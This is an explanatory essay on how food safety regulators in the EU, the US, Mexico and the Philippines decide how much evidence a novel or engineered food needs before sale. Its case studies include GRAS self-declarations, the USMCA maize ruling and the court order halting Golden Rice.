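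The default affects how much evidence is gathered later, because it determines who has a reason to pay for research. A company that cannot sell a food without testing it will usually run the tests if it expects to make enough money. But a small company may be unable to afford them, and nobody counts the harmless foods that never go on sale as a result.

### Novel and engineered foods in the European Union

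The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2015/2283 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2015) defines a food as novel if people in the EU did not eat it to a significant degree before 15 May 1997 and it belongs to one of ten categories, which include foods from animals, plants and microbes. Under Article 7, the European Commission may authorise a novel food only if, "on the basis of the scientific evidence available", it poses no safety risk to human health.

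Taken alone, that wording would favour foods that nobody had studied, since there would be no evidence against them. But Article 10 requires the applicant to supply scientific evidence that the food does not pose a safety risk. EFSA then has nine months to assess the food, not counting time spent waiting for any extra data it requests. Among other things, it considers whether the food is as safe as comparable foods already on the market. The Commission then has seven months to propose a decision, on which the member states vote. The Commission can also require warnings on the label, limit the amount companies may use, or order monitoring after sale.

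Dried yellow mealworms went through this procedure. In January 2021, EFSA concluded that they were safe in the proposed uses, but that people allergic to crustaceans or dust mites might react to them. The Commission authorised them a few months later and required a warning on the label. The assessors had predicted a possible harm from the resemblance between insect and crustacean proteins, without waiting for complaints.

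In June 2022, EFSA suspended its assessments of applications for cannabidiol (CBD), a compound from the hemp plant. It had too few data on how CBD affects the liver, hormones and the nervous system, among other things. EFSA had not concluded that CBD was unsafe in food, but the applicants had to supply the missing data before they could get an authorisation.

Engineered foods have separate rules. The EU's first novel food law, Regulation 258/97, covered them until the EU adopted more detailed controls in 2003, according to David Jukes of the University of Reading. The European Commission still lists them as excluded from novel food law. Under Regulation 1829/2003, an engineered food must not harm human health, animal health or the environment, and nobody may sell it unless the applicant has "adequately and sufficiently demonstrated" this. Authorisations last ten years, after which the company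 must apply for renewal and report any new information about risks. Authorisations for novel foods normally have no expiry date.

The EU therefore places the burden of proof on the seller for both engineered and novel foods, but it requires more evidence for engineered ones. A company with a new engineered soybean normally has to run a 90-day feeding study in rats, while someone importing an unfamiliar bean from another continent may not have to test it on rats at all.

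### What 25 years of eating can show

That importer can use an easier procedure if the bean has a history of safe use. Under the regulation (EUR-Lex, 2021), data on the bean's composition must support its safety, and a substantial number of people in some country outside the EU must have eaten it as part of their usual diet for 25 years or more. Non-food uses and uses unrelated to normal diets do not count, according to a European Parliament summary, so a long record as a medicine is not enough.

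The importer notifies the Commission, which passes the documents to the member states and EFSA. They have four months to raise reasoned safety objections, and the Commission authorises the food if they raise none. After an objection, the importer can still apply but has to supply data that answer it, and EFSA then assesses the data.

This is an argument from ignorance in legal form. Its unstated premise is that 25 years of eating a harmful food would have revealed the harm. That is true of fast-acting poisons and of some slow harms. If a disease took an average of 15 years to appear, with a standard deviation of four, about 99% of the people whose disease began in the first year would be ill by the end of the 25th.

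But people also have to connect the illness with the food, and they may not do so even after a long time. In the 1950s, doctors described a kidney disease that was common in certain farming villages in the Balkans. It took until 2007 for researchers to publish strong evidence that the cause was aristolochic acid, a poison from a weed whose seeds had got into the wheat that villagers had long used for bread.

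Trans fats are an even clearer example, because almost everyone ate them. American food companies used partially hydrogenated oils, the main artificial source of these fats, for decades and treated them as safe. In 1990, two Dutch researchers, Ronald Mensink and Martijn Katan, reported an experiment in which 59 volunteers ate diets with different fats, each for three weeks. Trans fats raised their harmful cholesterol and lowered the protective kind. Later studies linked the fats to heart disease, and in 2015 the FDA withdrew the oils' status as safe. The CDC had estimated that removing the remaining trans fats from food could prevent 3,000 to 7,000 deaths from heart disease a year. That was at most about 2% of such deaths, too few for anyone to notice from experience, but a short trial that measured cholesterol revealed the danger.

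A food's good safety record in one country may also not apply in another, where people may cook it differently, eat more of it or have different genes and allergies. New Zealanders had grown kiwi fruit commercially for decades before doctors first published a case of kiwi allergy, in 1981, and it is now a fairly common fruit allergy in Europe. Few people would ban kiwi fruit for that reason, but the example shows that a history of safe use is only evidence that a food did no large or obvious harm to the people who ate it in a particular way, not that it is safe for everyone.

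A lack of objections within the four-month limit is good evidence of safety only if the assessors had enough information to find a reason to object. Requiring compositional data helps, because a chemist can look for toxins that people who ate the food might never have linked to an illness. But if the importer has little data on long-term health, the member states' lack of objections adds almost no evidence that the food is safe in the long term.

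### Self-declared safety in the United States

American law has no general category of novel food. Since 1958, a company that adds a new substance to food has needed FDA approval unless an exemption applies. The most important exemption is for substances that are "generally recognized as safe", or GRAS. According to Teknoscienze, a trade publisher, scientific evidence or a record of significant consumption must show that the substance is safe for its intended use, and this information must be generally available and accepted by experts. Only consumption before 1958 counts.

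On paper, this is a demanding test, and a lack of reported harm is not enough to meet it. "Safe" means that competent scientists are reasonably certain that the substance is not harmful in its intended use. If a company relies on scientific studies, FDA rules require the same quantity and quality of evidence as for an approved additive.

The weakness is that a company can decide for itself that its ingredient meets the test, without telling the FDA. Many companies choose to send a notice, and if the FDA is satisfied, it replies that it has "no questions." Thomas Neltner and colleagues examined 451 such notices from 1997 to 2012. An employee of the manufacturer had made the safety decision in 22% of them, an employee of a consulting firm in 13%, and a panel chosen by the manufacturer or a consulting firm in the rest. In no case had an independent party chosen the people who made the decision.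 This does not show that the decisions were wrong, but the study covers only those that companies were willing to show the FDA.

A "no questions" letter from the FDA is some evidence that an ingredient is safe. For example, if the FDA's review has a 50% chance of catching a real harm, the letter lowers a 10% chance of harm to about 5%. But if the FDA never heard of the ingredient, its silence is no evidence of safety. In 2024, the FDA judged that tara flour was not GRAS, two years after hundreds of people had reported falling ill.

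The FDA applies similar principles to engineered crops. In a 1992 policy, it presumed that the genetic material added to a plant would be GRAS, so it focused on new proteins and other changes in the food. It offers developers a voluntary consultation, in which they usually submit a summary of their safety data, including a comparison with conventional varieties. The FDA then sends a letter saying that it has no further questions and reminding developers that they are legally responsible for the food's safety. Promoters sometimes describe this letter as an approval, but it is not one. Developers have routinely taken part, partly because buyers would be reluctant to handle a crop that had not been through the process.

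Crops that make their own insecticide are subject to a stricter rule because EPA regulates the insecticidal protein as a pesticide. The agency must find a "reasonable certainty" of no harm before food may contain the protein, so it did not approve StarLink maize for human food even though no allergies to it had been confirmed.

| Type of food | What happens before sale | If nobody has enough evidence |
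|---|---|---|
| Novel food in the EU | EFSA assesses the applicant's data and the Commission decides | The company may not sell it |
| Traditional food from outside the EU | The importer documents 25 years of use | The Commission authorises it unless someone objects within four months |
| Engineered food in the EU | The applicant must demonstrate safety, and the Commission decides | The company may not sell it |
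| GRAS ingredient in the US | The company judges the safety itself and may notify the FDA | Selling it is unlawful, but the FDA may not know |
| Engineered crop in the US | The developer may consult the FDA, and needs a separate finding for any insecticide in the plant | The FDA can ask questions, but must act against the food if it wants to stop a sale |

The two systems therefore differ mainly in what happens when a company is too confident about a food's safety. In Europe, an official has a chance to notice the mistake before anyone eats the food. In the United States, the mistake may become known only if customers become ill in a way that doctors recognise.

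### Mexico's restrictions on engineered maize

Governments also need evidence when they restrict trade. In February 2023, Mexico banned engineered maize in dough and tortillas, and told its agencies to phase it out of other food and animal feed. The United States challenged both measures under the USMCA, the two countries' trade agreement with Canada. According to the US Trade Representative's *United States Welcomes Mexico’s Actions Towards Resolving USMCA Biotech Corn Dispute*, American companies exported $5.6 billion of maize to Mexico in 2024, more than to any other country.

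Under the agreement, measures to protect health must be based on relevant international standards or on a risk assessment suited to the circumstances. A government may act provisionally when the scientific evidence is insufficient, but it must then seek more evidence and complete an assessment within a reasonable time. As the complaining party, the United States had to show that Mexico had broken these rules, but it did not have to prove that engineered maize was safe.

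The United States argued that Mexico had approved many types of engineered maize over the years and had no risk assessment to justify changing its position. Mexico answered that it had gathered scientific evidence of risks from the inserted proteins and from glyphosate residues. It also argued that Mexicans eat far more maize than people elsewhere, much of it in tortillas, which undergo little processing. Mexico was also concerned about engineered genes spreading into its many native maize varieties, which are important to Indigenous and farming communities.

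On 20 December 2024, the panel upheld all seven American claims. It did not accept the studies Mexico had collected as an adequate risk assessment, and found that Mexico had not based its measures on such an assessment or on international standards. But it accepted that Mexico's concerns were genuine, and suggested that Mexico address them through a proper assessment.

Mexico had good reason to measure how much maize its people ate and to commission better tests, because they eat so much of it as tortillas. Feeding rats a diet of 33% maize leaves a wide safety margin only for people who eat little maize. If a family gets 30% of its food from maize, the share in the rats' diet is only a tenth higher, and the margin almost disappears. The same study may therefore be much weaker evidence of safety for Mexicans than for Americans. However, eating more maize was not itself evidence that the maize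 harmed anyone.

After the ruling, the US agriculture secretary, Tom Vilsack, said in a department statement that Mexico's measures "ran counter to decades' worth of evidence" that agricultural biotechnology is safe. The panel's finding was narrower, that Mexico had not properly assessed the risk. A country can fail to do that whether or not the risk is real, so reading the ruling as proof that the maize is safe repeats the mistake newspapers made in 1999.

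Critics objected to the questions the panel asked. *Trade Panel Rules Against Food Sovereignty, Indigenous Rights and Biodiversity* (Treat, 2025), an analysis for the Institute for Agriculture and Trade Policy, presents the decree as part of a wider transition to more sustainable farming. The institute had argued that Mexico was entitled to act because the trade agreement also contains commitments on Indigenous rights and biodiversity. This is a serious argument about values that no feeding study could answer. But Mexico had also claimed to be protecting people's health, and it was reasonable to ask for an assessment of that claim.

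In February 2025, Mexico declared the disputed measures void, and the US government welcomed the step. A month later, Mexico amended its constitution to ban the planting of engineered maize. The amendment leaves the evaluation of other uses, including imports for food, to ordinary law. The trade rules behind the ruling remain in force. The Rio Times' *Mexico Says USMCA Trade Pact Lasts 10 Years* (2026) reports that the United States declined a 16-year renewal of the pact, but Mexico's economy secretary says it will run for ten more years, with yearly reviews.

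### Golden Rice and the benefit of the doubt

In the Philippines, a lack of evidence had the opposite effect and stopped two crops that regulators had already approved, Golden Rice and Bt eggplant. Golden Rice is engineered to contain beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Bt eggplant has a bacterial gene for a protein that kills certain insects. According to the Philippine Court of Appeals ruling, the developer of Golden Rice, the Philippine Rice Research Institute (PhilRice), applied for field trials in February 2017, and opponents sent a joint protest letter that April.

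In October 2022, a group led by MASIPAG, a network of farmers and scientists, asked the Supreme Court for a writ of kalikasan ("nature"), a court order that protects the constitutional right to a healthy environment. According to the law firm Palasan Law, the group wanted the government to stop the commercial planting of Golden Rice and to stop issuing permits for the eggplant. The Supreme Court issued an initial writ and sent the case to the Court of Appeals.

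The court's procedural rules favoured the petitioners. When there is no full scientific certainty about whether a human activity causes an environmental effect, Philippine courts must apply the precautionary principle and give the right to a healthy environment "the benefit of the doubt". This rule is stronger than the Rio Declaration, which does not specify which side courts should favour.

On 17 April 2024, the court revoked the permits for commercial planting. Its reason was the lack of "full scientific certainty" about the crops' effects, "good or bad", according to Philippine News Agency's *CA issues Writ of Kalikasan vs. Golden Rice, Bt Eggplant*. Rappler reports that the order was to last until government agencies submitted "proof of safety and compliance with all legal requirements". *CA halts planting of Golden Rice, Bt Eggplant* (Galvez, 2024) reports that the court also stopped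 the field testing, use and import of engineered organisms in general until the government had stronger procedures for risk assessment and monitoring.

In August 2024, the court lifted that general ban because companies and researchers with other applications had not had a chance to be heard, the Inquirer reports. The court kept the orders against the two crops.

The petitioners called the decision a victory for farmers' constitutional rights in a statement reproduced in *Victory for farmers, people, and planet!!!* (Ballescas, 2024). A column reposted by the Genetic Literacy Project (2024) accused the court of misinterpreting the precautionary principle. PhilRice has asked the Supreme Court to reverse the decision, and argues that the rice, known locally as Malusog Rice, could greatly benefit poor communities.

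The petitioners were right that regulators, not the public, should have to produce the evidence about a crop they have approved. The court was entitled to stop planting if the agencies had not followed the law. But no food can meet a standard of "full scientific certainty", and "proof of safety" has no clear meaning unless somebody chooses a margin. Under the rule of three, 30,000 children would have to eat the rice without a reaction before the court could be 95% confident that fewer than one child in 10,000 would react. The court set no such figure, so the agencies cannot know in advance when they have done enough.

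The words "good or bad" also weaken the court's argument. If nobody can be certain how much good Golden Rice would do, stopping it might do very little harm or might cause some children to lose their sight. A rule that gives one side the benefit of the doubt leaves out the risk to those children. The court could have compared the possible harms of planting and not planting, and allowed limited planting with monitoring if that seemed best.

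It could also have treated the crops separately. Bt eggplant makes an insecticidal protein and may exchange genes with related plants. Golden Rice makes a nutrient that people already eat in carrots, and rice mostly pollinates itself. Regulators normally assess crops case by case because evidence that settles a question about one crop may be irrelevant to another.

In a similar earlier case, the Philippine Supreme Court stopped field tests of the eggplant in December 2015 and declared the government's rules on engineered crops void. Vistan (2016) interpreted that decision as an instruction to write better rules, because the court recognised that it could not ban engineered organisms without legislation. The government issued new rules in 2016, and in July the court reversed its decision, holding that the dispute was moot because the tests were already over. It therefore left open how much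 evidence the precautionary principle requires.

The Supreme Court was still reviewing the 2024 ruling in December 2025, according to a US Department of Agriculture report described by Manila Bulletin (2025). ISAAA's *The Future of Food and Law II* (2026) reports that regulators approved another engineered crop, a rice with extra iron and zinc, for commercial planting in April 2026.

ISAAA promotes agricultural biotechnology and was a party to the earlier eggplant case. The same article describes a two-day event it held for Philippine judges in autumn 2026 with CropLife Philippines, an industry group. Representatives of the Supreme Court and the Court of Appeals attended. One speaker told the audience that a decade of global data had confirmed that approved biotech crops have no adverse health effects. A judge who hears this claim in court should ask which effects the researchers looked for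 and how large an effect they could have missed. The organisers were entitled to make their case, but judges who may rule on these crops should also hear from critics.

### Rules under revision

In December 2025, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on rules for plants made with "new genomic techniques", which include gene editing and the transfer of genes between plants that can interbreed. If conventional breeding could have produced the same changes, the developer would no longer need a safety assessment. Authorities would only check that the plant met the criteria for this exemption, which concern the number and type of changes to its DNA. The Commission's 2023 proposal set the limit at 20 changes. Plants that tolerate weedkillers would not qualify, and edited plants that don't qualify would still go through the system for engineered organisms.

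The new rules would require less evidence before qualifying plants could be sold. ANSES, the French food safety agency, criticised the scientific basis of the proposed criteria, while EFSA defended them. Counting genetic changes is a crude way to judge danger, since a single change can raise the level of a toxin. But conventional breeding can also raise toxin levels, as the Lenape potato showed, and European law does not normally require safety tests of new conventional varieties. The exemption would extend that presumption of safety to edited plants that conventional breeding could also have produced. It would apply only two years after the regulation enters into force, so in late 2026 these plants still need full authorisation.

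American officials have proposed to move in the other direction on food ingredients. In March 2025, the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., told the FDA to explore ending companies' freedom to declare an ingredient GRAS without notifying the agency. That September, the government's regulatory agenda included a planned rule to make notices compulsory. Such a rule would require companies to show the FDA more evidence before sale, but it would not necessarily raise the scientific standard, which is already high on paper. Its main benefit would be to let the FDA know which ingredients companies were using and question the weakest safety claims. Until a rule takes effect, companies need not tell the FDA about their GRAS conclusions.

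In December 2024, a federal court in California struck down the US Department of Agriculture's 2020 rules for engineered plants because the department had not adequately justified them. Those rules had exempted many plants from review, including some with a single edit that conventional breeding could also have produced. The ruling brought back the older rules, which apply mainly to plants that developers make with genes or tools from plant pests, such as *Agrobacterium*. Developers of those plants need permission for field trials and must submit data on pest risks before farmers can grow the plants freely.

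The decision therefore requires more evidence for some plants that the 2020 rules had exempted. It matters less for edited plants that contain no pest DNA, because the older rules often did not cover them either. Both sets of rules concern risks to other plants and to farming, so a developer can satisfy them without testing whether the crop is safe to eat.
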